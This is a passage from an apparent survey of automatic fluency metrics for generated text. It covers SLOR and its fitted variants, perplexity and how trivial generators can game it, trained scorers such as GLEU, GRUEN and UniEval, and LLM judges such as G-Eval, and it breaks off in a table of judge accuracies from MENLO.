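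A reference might add information about fluency because raters do not fully separate fluency from content. One rater gave "In Forster's A Passage to India is created." the highest mark for fluency and the lowest for content, while another did the reverse. Some of what ROUGE-L adds may therefore be information about content that influenced the fluency ratings.

### Ten South Asian languages

Kanumolu, Madasu and colleagues (2023), in *Unsupervised Approach to Evaluate Sentence-Level Fluency*, tested SLOR on six Indo-Aryan and four Dravidian languages. They trained recurrent networks on 100,000 news sentences per language and correlated SLOR with human fluency scores on 500 test sentences. The highest correlation for each language was 0.60 for Hindi, 0.55 for Kannada, 0.52 for Marathi, 0.50 for Gujarati, 0.43 for Telugu, 0.42 for Sinhala, 0.35 for Bengali, 0.33 for Malayalam, 0.24 for Odia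 and 0.15 for Tamil.

These figures are hard to compare with the compression results because of how the researchers made the test sentences. They translated English sentences with Google Translate and had native speakers edit them until each set contained 200 perfect sentences and 100 at each of three lower levels. To lower a sentence's level, the editors misspelled, omitted or repeated a word or, for the lowest level, made the sentence incomprehensible. These fixed numbers guarantee a wide spread of quality, which raises correlations, and the deliberate errors may differ from those of real systems. Each best result is also the highest of up to twelve versions of the network on the same 500 sentences, so it is somewhat inflated.

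The choice of model made a large difference. On the Hindi sentences, the same type of network scored 0.22 with one set of word representations and 0.60 with another, which came from a much larger model of Indian languages. The model's fluency scores were also too low for fluent sentences that contained numbers or abbreviations. For example, people gave full marks to a Telugu sentence about a football manager who held the post from 1950 until his death in 1963, but the model scored it one level lower.

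### Fitting the corrections

SLOR assumes that word frequency matters exactly as much for every model and that dividing by the number of tokens removes the effect of length. Tjuatja and colleagues replaced these assumptions with two numbers estimated from human ratings, in a score called MORCELA:

$$\text{MORCELA}(S)=\frac{\ln p_M(S)-\beta\sum_{t\in S}\ln p(t)+\gamma}{|S|}$$

With β = 1 and γ = 0, this is SLOR. They fitted β and γ separately for each model on 1,450 sentences from a linguistics journal, always testing on sentences left out of the fitting. The largest gains raised the correlation with people's ratings by 0.17 over SLOR. That closed 46% of the gap to 0.860, the correlation between two randomly chosen halves of the raters, which implies a rise from roughly 0.49 to 0.66.

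The best β was below 1 for every model, and it was generally lower for larger models. The example of France and Tuvalu shows why. Suppose a better model gives "Tuvalu" a probability of 0.002 after "He is a citizen of", ten times the earlier figure. The context now makes "Tuvalu" 2,000 times as likely as it is on its own, so SLOR rises to 4.37, above the 4.04 for France. SLOR now overcorrects, favouring the sentence with the rarer word. With β = 0.5 the two sentences score the same again. Tjuatja and colleagues confirmed that models better at predicting rare words in context generally need a smaller correction.

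The best γ was positive for every model, which raises the scores of short sentences relative to long ones. A positive γ probably helps because the first few tokens of any sentence have little context and so get low probabilities, and they make up a larger share of a short sentence. The length term alone produced much of the improvement for small models, while adjusting β alone did little.

These corrections need human ratings, and SLOR's main attraction was that it needed none. The fitted values also come from linguists' examples, so an evaluator would have to check whether they suit summaries or dialogue. *Do We Need Neural Models to Explain Human Judgments of Acceptability?* (2019) gives a reason for caution, because SLOR did badly there on sentences by non-native writers. The paper therefore also tested scores that corrected for word frequency but not length.

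### Probability depends on the message

Even with a perfect correction for length and rare words, a sentence's probability would still depend on how common its message is. Hu and colleagues model this probability as the combined result of what the writer wants to convey and whether the writer makes an error in conveying it. A grammatical sentence with an unusual message can therefore be less probable than an ungrammatical one with a common message. GPT-2, an early language model, gives the ungrammatical "The moon emerge" a higher probability than the grammatical "The moons emerge", since people mostly write about a single moon.

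If two sentences convey the same message, this effect largely cancels out. Researchers therefore often test models on minimal pairs, which differ in a single error. Hu and colleagues tested GPT-2 and the much larger Llama-3-70B on English sentence pairs from several datasets, and the models gave the grammatical sentence the higher probability about 80% of the time. They then ignored the pairing and tested whether a score could separate all the grammatical sentences from all the ungrammatical ones. They tried log-probability, average log-probability, SLOR and two other corrections, and measured each by the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a randomly chosen grammatical sentence outscores a randomly chosen ungrammatical one. Average log-probability and SLOR did best, but no score exceeded 0.75, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.

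Critics have taken this overlap as evidence that language models do not capture grammaticality. Hu and colleagues reply that their account predicts it, because even a model that has learned grammar perfectly must give unlikely messages low probabilities. Either way, the overlap limits fluency scoring. Using one cut-off to reject bad sentences about any subject is the harder, unpaired task. Comparing two systems on the same inputs is easier, since their outputs should convey similar messages. Even then, a system that replaces an unusual name with "he" will raise its output's probability without making it more fluent, so adequacy needs a separate check.

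### Reading the probabilities or asking the model

Modern language models can also answer questions about a sentence, so one can ask them for a judgment instead of reading their probabilities. Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, compared the two methods on six models. For a sentence that begins "The keys to the cabinet", one can compare the probabilities of "is" and "are" directly, or ask the model which word is more likely to come next. Reading the probabilities generally gave results as good as or better than asking. The further a question was from simple next-word prediction, the less its answers matched the probabilities.

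That result depended on the models and the prompts. *How to Make the Most of LLMs' Grammatical Knowledge for Acceptability Judgments* (Ide, Nishida and colleagues, 2024) compared two methods on 67,000 English minimal pairs, such as "These casseroles disgust Kayla" and "These casseroles disgusts Kayla". One method compares the log-probabilities of the two sentences. The other asks the model whether each sentence is acceptable and measures how much probability it gives to "Yes" rather than "No".

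| Model | Higher log-probability | Higher probability of "Yes" |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 | 79.6% | 73.6% |
| Llama-3, trained to follow instructions | 77.1% | 88.9% |
| Qwen2 | 80.4% | 89.0% |
| Qwen2, trained to follow instructions | 79.7% | 86.8% |

The majority vote of 20 crowdworkers was right on 88.6% of the pairs. Prefacing each sentence with a statement that it is grammatically acceptable before comparing log-probabilities raised Llama-3's accuracy from 79.6% to 84.4%. When this method was combined with the "Yes" method, Qwen2 scored 1.6 points above the crowdworkers. Asking a model to choose between two sentences labelled A and B worked less well than the "Yes" method in most cases, partly because models tended to pick one label more often. All the methods did poorly on pairs in which the bad sentence contained the same words as the good one in a different order. The comparison omits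 SLOR because the models' training data were not public.

The "Yes" method also has an advantage when sentences have little in common. *Why Do LLMs Accept Generics?* (2026) studied general statements such as "Mosquitoes carry malaria", whose acceptability depends more on meaning than on form. The models' answers agreed with people's ratings better than the average log-probability of a phrase such as "carry malaria" after "Mosquitoes" did. This is probably because such statements differ in every word, so word frequency and length affect the probabilities, as Hu and colleagues' account would suggest for unpaired sentences.

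Computing SLOR or perplexity requires a model that exposes the probabilities of arbitrary tokens, which usually means one with openly available weights. Hu and Levy report that OpenAI removed access to these probabilities for one of its models two days before a conference accepted their paper.

### Bad text with low perplexity

All of these scores assume that more probable text is better, at least after correction. *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026) shows how perplexity can mislead on individual continuations of a text. The two continuations with the lowest perplexity were one made up of repetitions and a well-formed one with very simple vocabulary and structure. The one with the highest was short and well-formed, but used the word "carrot" to describe a sound. Repetition lowers perplexity because a language model soon assigns high probability to more of the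 same text.

Work on diffusion language models has made this weakness serious. These models start from a fully corrupted text and repair many positions at once, instead of writing one word after another. Calculating the probabilities they give to a text is impractical, so researchers score their output with a separate model, typically GPT-2 Large, and call the result generative perplexity.

In *Hacking Generative Perplexity*, Franca and Tong (2026) built four generators that require no training and produce nonsense. One lists the 400 most common tokens in order of frequency, beginning with a comma, "the" and a full stop, then repeats the list. The table compares its output with real web text and the output of trained systems, using texts of 1,024 tokens. Unigram entropy measures how evenly a text spreads its tokens over different words, and a low value is a sign of repetition.

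| Source of the text | Generative perplexity | Unigram entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Real web text | 17.1 | 5.48 |
| Cycle of 400 common tokens | 19.6 | 5.93 |
| Plaid, a diffusion model | 20.7 | 5.32 |
| A standard word-by-word language model | 35.3 | 5.58 |
| MDLM, a diffusion model | 110.5 | 5.64 |

The list contains no sentences, but it gets a lower perplexity than almost every trained system. This is probably because the last 624 tokens repeat the first 400, so the scoring model can predict them from the earlier text. Even if the model predicted those repeats perfectly, the first 400 tokens would need a perplexity of about 2,000 to give 19.6 overall. Averaging over the whole text hides the gibberish at the beginning.

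*Generative Frontiers* (2026) explains that researchers added unigram entropy to catch repetitive text, but the list has a higher entropy than real text because it uses 400 words about equally often. *RangeSWA* (2026) adds a third measure, the share of four-word sequences that recur within a text, and recommends reading all three together. The third measure should catch the list, which repeats whole runs of words, but it would not catch nonsense without repeats.

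Combining scores does not fix the problem when researchers only average them over many texts. *Simple Diffusion Language Models Are More Effective Few-Step Generators Than Reported* (2026) proves that a generator can achieve the best possible trade-off between any two such scores by repeating at most two texts. *Open CDLM* (2026) gives a practical example with 512 texts, of which 205 were repetitive (perplexity 4.14, low entropy) and 307 were random pieces of text stitched together (perplexity 22.16, high entropy). The mixture had a perplexity 25% lower than that of the reference texts and almost exactly the same entropy, although both groups were bad.

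Part of this criticism is about variety, not fluency. A system that produces the same good paragraph every time is a poor generator, but the paragraph is still fluent. For fluency, the important failures are those within a single text, such as the list of common tokens.

Perplexity still partly matched human judgments of ordinary systems. Franca and Tong had nine people compare the first 35 words of texts from twelve trained generators and from real text, choosing the one with better fluency, coherence and local structure. Ranking the twelve generators by perplexity gives a Spearman correlation of 0.66 with the human ranking, calculated from the figures in the paper. The best of four large language models used as judges reached 0.67. The three generators with the highest perplexity were also the three that people rated lowest, but people ranked the generator with the lowest perplexity ninth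 of the twelve.

Franca and Tong show mathematically why the lowest perplexity is the wrong target. The generator with the lowest possible perplexity always produces the one text to which the scoring model assigns the highest probability. Even a generator that matched the scoring model's distribution exactly would have a higher perplexity. The same is true of a biased coin that lands heads 60% of the time. Its most probable sequence of 100 tosses is 100 heads, with a perplexity of 1.67 per toss. A typical sequence has about 40 tails and a perplexity of 1.96, so a perplexity of 1.67 is a sign that something is wrong with the tosses.

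People regularly choose words that are not the most predictable. *Voice Under Revision* (2026) measured the GPT-2 perplexity of personal narratives before and after three AI systems rewrote them. The average was 22.8 for the originals, 17.7 for the rewrites by GPT-5.4, 20.7 for those by Claude Sonnet and 21.8 for those by Gemini 3.1 Pro. The rewrites were therefore more predictable under GPT-2, but this does not show that readers would find them more fluent. It is safer to compare a system's perplexity with that of good human text of the same kind, and to treat a much lower value as a reason to read the output.

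## Training a model to score fluency

The probability a language model assigns to a text depends on how common its message is as well as how fluent it is. Researchers train scorers on labelled examples to try to isolate fluency. Human fluency ratings are the obvious labels, but they are expensive, so researchers have mostly looked for labels they could get in bulk. These include whether a person or a machine wrote the text, whether a linguist judged it acceptable, whether a program corrupted it, and which of two versions is better. A scorer learns to detect whatever distinguishes the labels, which may not be fluency.

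### Human or machine

Gamon, Aue and Smets (2005), in *Sentence-level MT evaluation without reference translations*, wanted to find, without references, the worst sentences produced by a system that translated Microsoft's technical documentation from English into French. They trained a support vector machine (SVM), an algorithm that looks for the boundary that best separates two groups, to distinguish 260,601 French sentences by human translators from 198,771 by the system. The SVM used the output of a grammar analyser, such as sequences of parts of speech and the structure of each phrase. A sentence's fluency score was the probability that a person had written it. This method assumes that machine output is "known a priori to be of much worse quality".

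The SVM correctly identified the source of 78% of the sentences left out of its training. Always guessing "human" would have been right for 57%. Gamon and colleagues then tested it on 500 sentences that one person had rated for fluency and six others for overall quality.

| Score | Correlation with fluency | Correlation with overall quality |
|---|---|---|
| SVM | 0.09 | 0.12 |
| Perplexity | 0.34 | 0.29 |
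| Perplexity × (1 − SVM probability) | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| BLEU, with a reference | 0.41 | 0.58 |

The SVM is almost useless alone, but combined with perplexity it matches BLEU at measuring fluency, without needing a reference. Multiplying the two scores worked better than a weighted sum, which reached 0.37. Gamon and colleagues could not explain why, but they saw the same effect on another 500 sentences. Their practical goal was to find the least fluent sentences, and the product also did this better than BLEU.

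The SVM could be 78% accurate and still have a correlation of 0.09 with the ratings because it learned how two sources differ, while the raters compared sentences from one source. Albrecht and Hwa (2007), in *A Re-examination of Machine Learning Approaches for Sentence-Level MT Evaluation*, found the same problem with a classifier that could also compare each sentence with references. With 53 features, it was nearly 90% accurate, but its correlation with human ratings of fluency and adequacy combined was 0.362, lower than the 0.423 of a version with nine features.

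*GLEU* (Mutton, Dras and colleagues, 2007) trained an SVM to separate 1,000 intact sentences from 1,000 artificial ones, each made by joining pieces of news stories into a 24-word string. When the pieces were single words, the results looked like "The war we're here in a spokesman Jeff Sluman 86 percent jump". The SVM used four measurements from three parsers, which are programs that work out a sentence's grammatical structure. For example, one parser deletes words until it can analyse the rest, so the number of deletions is a rough measure of how badly formed the sentence is. Twenty native speakers scored 50 sentences, and GLEU's correlation with their scores was 0.40, compared with 0.34 for the best single parser measurement. The lowest correlation between any two judges was 0.47.

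For a second trial, Mutton and colleagues added generators that chose the most probable words for a given grammatical pattern. One parser, which also uses probabilities, scored the output of two of these generators above real news sentences (0.60 and 0.57 against 0.52), while people scored it far below (0.39 and 0.44 against 0.93). GLEU, which combines the parsers, scored the real sentences well above both. Over both trials, its correlation with human scores was 0.43, against 0.23 for the best single parser. Combining parsers therefore reduced the effect of any one parser's bias. But most of the generated text was badly broken, and they left text of near-human quality to future work.

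The human-or-machine label stops being useful when machine text is nearly as fluent as human text. Suppose that 5% of human sentences and 80% of machine sentences contain a clumsy phrase. In an equal mixture, a sentence with a clumsy phrase has a 94% chance of being machine-written, so the classifier learns to penalize clumsiness. If better systems bring the machine figure down to 6%, the chance is only 55%. The classifier then gains almost nothing from clumsy phrases and will rely on other differences, such as word choice or sentence length. A classifier trained on the CNN/DailyMail summaries would even learn to give higher scores to the less fluent texts, because the experts found the human references less fluent than most systems' output.

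### Grammar errors and acceptability

Labels that mark errors directly do not depend on who wrote the text. They had an early success in grammatical error correction, where a system rewrites sentences by language learners. Napoles, Sakaguchi and Tetreault (2016), in *There's No Comparison*, scored each rewritten sentence by the errors left in it:

$$\text{score}=1-\frac{\text{errors}}{\text{tokens}}$$

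They counted errors with two existing tools, the proprietary e-rater and the open-source LanguageTool, and ranked 12 correction systems by their average scores. The Spearman correlation with a human ranking was 0.852 for e-rater and 0.808 for LanguageTool. The best reference-based metric also reached 0.852, but it needed 20 references per sentence. (That metric is also called GLEU, but it counts n-grams and is unrelated to the parser-based one.)

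In one example where the error counts did better, a system changed a learner's "contact with anyone" to "communicate with people", and no reference contained these changes. The reference-based metrics ranked the sentence below 75% of about 15,000 other outputs, while both error counts ranked it in the top quarter.

Error correction is an easy case for tools such as e-rater, because the output stays close to the input and most of the remaining errors are of kinds they detect. An error count also ignores meaning, so a system could score well by producing a correct sentence about something else. Napoles and colleagues therefore combined e-rater's score with the reference-based one, which raised the correlation to 0.885. They chose the best weighting on the same 12 systems, so 0.885 is an upper limit. According to the survey *Chinese Grammatical Error Correction* (2025), more recent work replaces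 the fixed tools with large language models that edit the output.

A broader source of labels is the Corpus of Linguistic Acceptability (CoLA), a set of 10,657 English sentences from linguistics publications, each marked acceptable or unacceptable. A developer can fine-tune a language model on CoLA to estimate the probability that a new sentence is acceptable, then use that probability as a fluency score or discard outputs that fall below a cut-off. But linguists choose examples to illustrate points of grammar, so a CoLA classifier may have seen few of the mistakes that text generators make, such as stopping halfway through a sentence or repeating a phrase three times.

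Zhu and Bhat (2020), in *GRUEN for Evaluating Linguistic Quality of Generated Text*, combined a CoLA classifier with other measures. For each sentence i, a language model called BERT computes the log-probability of every word given all the other words in the sentence, and these add up to l. A second copy of BERT, fine-tuned on CoLA, gives an acceptability score g. The grammaticality of a text with n sentences is

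$$y_g=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(l_i+g_i)$$

GRUEN subtracts 0.1 each time two sentences overlap too much on one of four measures and each time neighbouring sentences have almost no meaning in common. A last term estimates whether the sentences are in a natural order. Zhu and Bhat found this term added little, and *Deepfake Text Detection* (2022) notes that the code they released leaves it out.

The table gives Spearman correlations with human ratings, calculated across individual texts. "Quality" means grammar and fluency. Novikova and colleagues collected the hotel and restaurant texts.

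| Text | Rating | ROUGE, best version | GRUEN |
|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries (CNN/DailyMail) | Grammar | 0.11 | 0.43 |
| Compressed sentences | Grammar | 0.41 | 0.50 |
| Simplified sentences | Grammar | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| Hotels (SFHOTEL) | Quality | −0.12 | 0.44 |
| Restaurants (SFREST) | Quality | −0.06 | 0.27 |
| Restaurants (BAGEL) | Quality | 0.10 | 0.19 |

ROUGE comes close only on the simplified sentences, which had eight references each. On the compressed sentences, GRUEN's Pearson correlation was 0.52, compared with 0.454 for SLOR on the same texts. Zhu and Bhat call GRUEN unsupervised because it needs no new ratings for a new dataset, but it still depends on CoLA's labels, and they tuned its thresholds and weights on human ratings of a validation set.

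Two examples from the GRUEN paper show the metric's limits. GRUEN marks down "Orellana shown red card for throwing grass at Sergio Busquets" because the CoLA classifier labels it ungrammatical, but leaving out "was" is normal in a headline. GRUEN's redundancy penalty also misses the repetition in "In 2012, Spain won the European Championships for a second time in 2012" because it checks for repetition only between sentences.

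Acceptability datasets in other languages also face the problem of making errors realistic. For Danish, the standard set was ScaLA, which takes correct sentences and either removes a word or swaps two. *DaLA* (Barmina, Norman and colleagues, 2025) instead starts from a list of common problems that Danish language authorities had compiled. It uses 14 functions to insert such errors, for example by confusing *nogle* and *nogen* (roughly "some" and "any") or *ligge* and *lægge* ("lie" and "lay"). The dataset contains 3,828 damaged sentences, each paired with its correct original. DaLA was on average 6% harder than ScaLA for large language models, and up to 15% harder for some. Nine of 11 models made no errors on the Danish part of another test, which covers only subject–verb agreement.

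A scorer that does well on crude errors may therefore miss the mistakes that Danes make. But DaLA's errors are human errors, and Barmina and colleagues point out that related languages such as Norwegian can influence a multilingual model's Danish. A list of native speakers' mistakes would not cover errors from that influence.

### Damaged text

A program can also create bad examples without any list of errors. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a Unified Multi-Dimensional Evaluator for Text Generation*, did this for UniEval, which scores several qualities by putting a yes/no question about each to a language model. The score for a text is

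$$s=\frac{P(\text{Yes})}{P(\text{Yes})+P(\text{No})}$$

The fluent training examples were human-written reference summaries. To make a disfluent one, Zhong and colleagues chose a random stretch of text, about five words long on average, and repeated it, deleted it or shuffled it. For example, "The city council voted to close the old bridge to cars" could become "The city council voted to close voted to close the old bridge to cars" (repeated), "The city council the old bridge to cars" (deleted) or "The city council old to bridge the close voted to cars" (shuffled).

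All of this damage disrupts the sequence of words, as when a system gets stuck in a loop or drops part of a sentence. It rarely produces subtler errors, such as a wrong preposition or an unidiomatic verb. None of the damaged examples resemble "The city council made a vote for closing the old bridge to cars," which is awkward but has no missing or misplaced words. Deletion can also create false labels, as Zhong and colleagues acknowledge. If "to cars" is deleted from "The city council voted to close the old bridge to cars," the sentence is still fluent, but the training data would label it disfluent.

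Before this stage, they trained the model on other yes/no tasks, including CoLA with the question "Is this a fluent and linguistically acceptable sentence?" They then tested UniEval against the expert ratings of CNN/DailyMail summaries that Fabbri and colleagues had collected. At the level of individual summaries, its Spearman correlation with the fluency ratings was 0.449, compared with 0.115 for ROUGE-1 and 0.356 for BARTScore, which uses the probability a language model gives to the summary. Without the earlier tasks, UniEval's correlation fell to 0.414. A correlation below 0.5 is respectable here because most of the summarization systems had nearly the same average fluency.

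UniEval also distinguished fluency from coherence in at least one clear case. In one summary, the footballer Harry Kane "has been released from the awards ceremony on Sunday" and "features in a new animation". The experts gave it full marks for fluency and the minimum for coherence. UniEval gave it 0.92 for fluency and 0.04 for coherence.

### Preferences and ratings

People who can't decide whether a text deserves a 3 or a 4 can often tell which of two texts reads better, and a model can learn to score fluency from such comparisons. In *Fluent Alignment with Disfluent Judges*, Samuel, Øvrelid and colleagues (2025) built such a scorer for Norwegian to compare ways of training chatbots.

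They collected pairs of texts from two sources. Some pairs were sentences from learners' essays with their corrected versions. For the others, they machine-translated clean Norwegian sentences into English and back, and treated the originals as the better versions. The scorer learns about grammar from the learners' pairs, and about odd word choices and traces of translation from the translated pairs.

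The scorer starts from NorMistral 11B, a language model with 11 billion parameters and extensive training on Norwegian. Samuel and colleagues added a scalar head, a small layer that turns the model's internal representation of a text into a single number r instead of next-token probabilities, and fine-tuned the model with the Bradley–Terry loss. For a better text w and a worse text l:

$$L=-\ln\sigma\big(r(w)-r(l)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

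The function σ turns the difference between the scores into the probability that w is the better text. If w scores 2 and l scores 0, that probability is 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. If the scores are swapped, the probability is 0.12 and the loss is 2.13. Training lowers the average loss by raising the score of w relative to that of l in each pair. The loss depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding 10 to every score would leave it unchanged, and a single score means little without another to compare it with.

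The order within each training pair comes from how the pair was made, not from anyone's stated preference. A correction is close to a human preference, but the translated pairs again rely on the human-or-machine label. The label is safer here than in the 2005 classifier because both texts in a pair have roughly the same content, so the scorer can't tell them apart by subject.

Samuel and colleagues used human preferences to check the scorer. Five native speakers each spent 15 to 20 hours comparing 300 pairs of chatbot answers from three models. When they agreed that one answer was more fluent, the scorer's ranking matched theirs 85.5% of the time. Individual annotators matched the consensus 83.2% of the time, excluding ties.

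The scorer's 85.5% agreement with the annotators is less impressive than it looks, because the three models differed so much in quality. Mistral Nemo lost about 90% of its comparisons. Going by the reported win rates, a rule that always favoured the answer from the generally better model would agree with the annotators about 86% of the time. The scorer did not know which model had written which answer, so its result is good evidence that it can rank these models, but weak evidence that it can pick the better of two answers from the same model.

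Samuel and colleagues mainly used the scorer to rank models. They sampled 16 answers from each model and averaged their scores, which cuts the random error to a quarter if the answers are independent. After conversion to percentages with σ, the three models scored 92.2%, 85.7% and 65.3%, in the same order as the human ranking. A score of 92.2% is the probability of beating a text with a score of 0, not the share of the text that is fluent, and the zero point is arbitrary.

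Training a model directly on ratings takes relatively few examples. In *Regression for Sentence-Level MT Evaluation with Pseudo References*, Albrecht and Hwa (2007) trained a model on ratings of translations from five systems and tested it on a sixth, rotating through all six. Using only fluency features, which compare a sentence with large collections of English text, the model's scores had a correlation of 0.459 with combined ratings of fluency and adequacy. Their other study suggests that about 2,000 rated sentences are enough for a trained model to match standard reference-based metrics.

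*BLEU Neighbors* (Ethayarajh and Sadigh, 2020) scores sentences using fewer than 400 rated examples per task. It uses BLEU without single-word matches to find the rated sentences that share n-grams with a new one, then averages their ratings. Some of the rated sentences are bad, so they are not references. For dialogue, the scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.47 with the average of 20 people's ratings, about equal to a typical single annotator's 0.46. The method did better than a typical annotator on open-ended sentences (0.58 against 0.47) and worse on summaries (0.33 against 0.41). The raters judged how typical a sentence was, which is close to fluency but also depends on content.

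### Cost, languages and unfamiliar text

| Label | Main cost | Languages in these studies |
|---|---|---|
| Human or machine | Almost none, if both kinds of text exist | French, English |
| Acceptability | Experts' judgments, or rules for inserting errors | English, Danish; similar data exists for many others |
| Damaged text | Clean text and a short program | English |
| Pairs | Corrected essays and translation models | Norwegian |
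| Ratings | Hundreds to thousands of human judgments | English |

Damaging text is the easiest method to apply to a new language, because repeating, deleting and shuffling parts of a text requires no knowledge of grammar. The Norwegian method needs a corpus of corrected essays and a good base model, which many languages lack. Native speakers still have to check the scorer, whatever labels it was trained on.

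Training on ratings has an advantage over training on human-or-machine labels when the scored text differs from the training data. Albrecht and Hwa trained one model on each, using Chinese-to-English translations from 2003. On translations from another year or another source language, the rating model's correlation was higher on all three test sets (0.466 against 0.384 on Arabic, for example). However, a model trained on ratings can still fail on new text. ADEM, a 2017 scorer trained on ratings of dialogue, at first seemed to agree well with people, but according to Ethayarajh and Sadigh, its developers later found that it generalized poorly and gave too much weight to response length.

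Training on damaged text may not help a model score other kinds of text at all. Zhong and colleagues applied UniEval, trained on damaged summaries, to the restaurant and hotel texts, where its correlations with naturalness were 0.333 and 0.320. Before training on damaged summaries, the same model reached 0.348 and 0.310. Most of its ability to score the new texts therefore came from the tasks it was trained on earlier.

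These failures affect the scores differently. A human-or-machine classifier can have high accuracy and almost no correlation with ratings, so its accuracy doesn't reveal the problem. An error detector that catches few kinds of errors gives nearly every sentence a perfect score. LanguageTool found only about a fifteenth as many errors as e-rater, and its average score for corrected sentences was 1.00 with a standard deviation of 0.01. Its average scores for each system still ranked the 12 systems well, but they are little help in judging any one sentence.

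The Norwegian scorer made the opposite error. Early in one training run, a chatbot's fluency score was only 87.5%, and it soon rose to about 93%. Samuel and colleagues read the answers and found that the early score was lower because the chatbot had replied in English more often, not because its Norwegian was worse. The score alone can't be used to tell these two causes apart.

BLEU Neighbors avoids some of these silent errors by giving no score when a sentence resembles fewer than five of the rated examples, or more than 66% of them. It therefore scores a smaller share of sentences when the text is unfamiliar. The share was 99% for summaries, 76% for dialogue and 41% for open-ended sentences.

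## Asking a large language model to rate fluency

A trained scorer is reliable only on text that resembles its training examples. Many evaluators now skip the training and ask a general-purpose language model, called an LLM judge, for a rating. An LLM judge needs no references or labelled examples and will rate any kind of text in many languages, but its ratings can look precise even when they mean very little.

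### The instructions

Most fluency prompts contain a definition of fluency, a description of each level of the scale, and an instruction to ignore the content. The model then either scores one text (a pointwise rating) or compares two (a pairwise rating). The evaluator can repeat the request and average the answers.

Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?*, used a fluency judge to detect a side effect. They steered language models towards a trait such as enthusiasm, either through the prompt or by changing the models' internal activations, and needed to know whether the writing suffered. Their judge, OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, used this scale:

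| Score | Description | Example in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Incomprehensible: word salad | "Tree happy run sky computer always" |
| 1 | Severe errors that impede the meaning | "He go store yesterday buy milk not have" |
| 2 | Understandable, but awkward or with small grammar mistakes | "The results was showing that experiment succeed good" |
| 3 | Fluent, but without a native speaker's nuance or style | "The experiment demonstrated positive results, showing success in the implementation" |
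| 4 | Flawless: natural and idiomatic | "The experiment yielded promising results, confirming the effectiveness of our approach" |

The judge sees only the text, not the question it answers, so it can't mark down a fluent answer for being off topic. For a similar reason, NIST's judges scored fluency before they saw the reference.

The examples for 0, 1 and 2 are easy to tell apart, but those for 3 and 4 are not. Some readers would find nothing wrong with "demonstrated positive results". The boundary between 3 and 4 matters most for current models, since the three that Xu and colleagues tested averaged between 3.60 and 3.81 without steering.

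The lowest average for a steered model was 2.89, which could reflect a slight drop in fluency across all outputs or a severe drop in some of them. For example, the average would be 2.89 if 70% of the outputs kept a score of 3.7 and the other 30% fell to 1. An evaluator should therefore report how many texts received each score as well as the average.

Xu and colleagues compared the model's scores with human scores on 432 outputs and found a Spearman correlation of 0.86. But those scores rated whether the text expressed the intended trait, so the correlation is not evidence that the fluency scores were accurate.

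### Listing what is not a defect

A judge may rate a text as disfluent for reasons the evaluator doesn't care about. In *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation*, Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o mini score worked solutions to mathematics problems from 1 to 100. Such solutions are full of LaTeX, the typesetting code for formulas, so the researchers told the judge not to penalize LaTeX commands and to penalize only repeated words or passages and garbage characters. They also removed the model's control tokens before scoring and told the judge to ignore whether the answer was correct.

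Coherent English without repetition scores 90 or above. Minor awkwardness puts a text between 75 and 89, and any characters from another language put it below 25. This scale is for detecting breakdowns in the text, so a sentence like "The results was showing that experiment succeed good" might lose only a few points, though it would fall in the middle of Xu and colleagues' scale.

The prompt's instructions also conflict. The judge must start from 100 and deduct points for each fault, for example 17 for a repetition loop. A text with one loop and no other faults would then score 83, but the rubric reserves 75–89 for texts with no meaningless repetition. Dao and colleagues ask for uneven numbers such as 67 or 91 to stop the judge from defaulting to multiples of five. This spreads out the scores but can't make the judge's distinctions any finer.

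### Comparing two texts

A pairwise judge reads two texts and chooses the more fluent one. Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs*, used Claude Sonnet 4.6 in this way, with fluency defined as grammaticality, coherence and readability. The judge also gave each text a score. For systems X and Y, with W wins for X and T ties in N comparisons, the win rate is

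$$\text{WR}(X/Y)=\frac{W+0.5\,T}{N}$$

Judges can favour a text because of its position in the prompt, so Anand and colleagues presented every pair in both orders. A judge that always chose the first text would then give each system one win per pair. The resulting win rate of 0.5 would correctly indicate that the judge's choices give no information about the texts.

### Averaging over possible ratings

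The method became popular through *G-Eval*, by Liu, Iter and colleagues (2023). They gave GPT-4 a definition of a quality, had it write out the steps for evaluating that quality, and then asked for a score. Whole-number scores produce many ties, so they weighted each possible score by the probability that the model would give it:

$$\text{score}=\sum_i p(s_i)\,s_i$$

Suppose the judge rates each of two summaries 4 with probability 0.6. It rates the first summary 5 with probability 0.3 and 3 with probability 0.1, and for the second those two probabilities are swapped. The summaries tie at 4 if we use only the most likely rating, but weighting each rating by its probability gives 4.2 and 3.8.

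GPT-4 did not give access to its probabilities, so Liu and colleagues sampled 20 ratings for each text and used the frequency of each score instead. In the invented example, individual ratings have a standard deviation of 0.6, so the average of 20 has a standard error of about 0.13. This is usually precise enough to distinguish 4.2 from 3.8, but not 4.2 from 4.1.

On the expert-rated news summaries of *SummEval*, GPT-4's fluency ratings had a Spearman correlation of 0.455 with the experts' ratings, almost the same as UniEval's 0.449. GPT-4 agreed with the experts less on fluency than on coherence, relevance or consistency, partly because most of the summarization systems were about equally fluent.

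### Accuracy against native speakers

The texts in *MENLO* vary more in quality. Native speakers of 47 language varieties rated pairs of chatbot answers from 1 to 5 on four qualities, with at least three raters per pair. For fluency, 450 people rated answers to 1,820 prompts, and the average rating was 4.01 with a standard deviation of 1.11. Raters agreed much more than in many earlier fluency studies, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.82 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). *MENLO* attributes this to detailed guidelines, screening tests for raters and expert feedback in each language.

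They then tested eight language models as judges on 1,766 pairs of answers. The table gives the share of pairs for which each judge's grades implied the same result as the human ratings (a win for the first answer, a win for the second, or a tie), with all four qualities combined.

| Judge | One answer at a time, no rubric | One answer at a time, rubric | Both answers together, no rubric | Both answers together, rubric |
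|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 33.5% | 40.5% | 54.1% | 57.1% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 34.5% | 37.4% | 56.3% | 55.3% |
| o3 | 45.1% | 45.1% | 58.0% | 58.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 38.7% | 41.7% | 57.0% | 59.2% |

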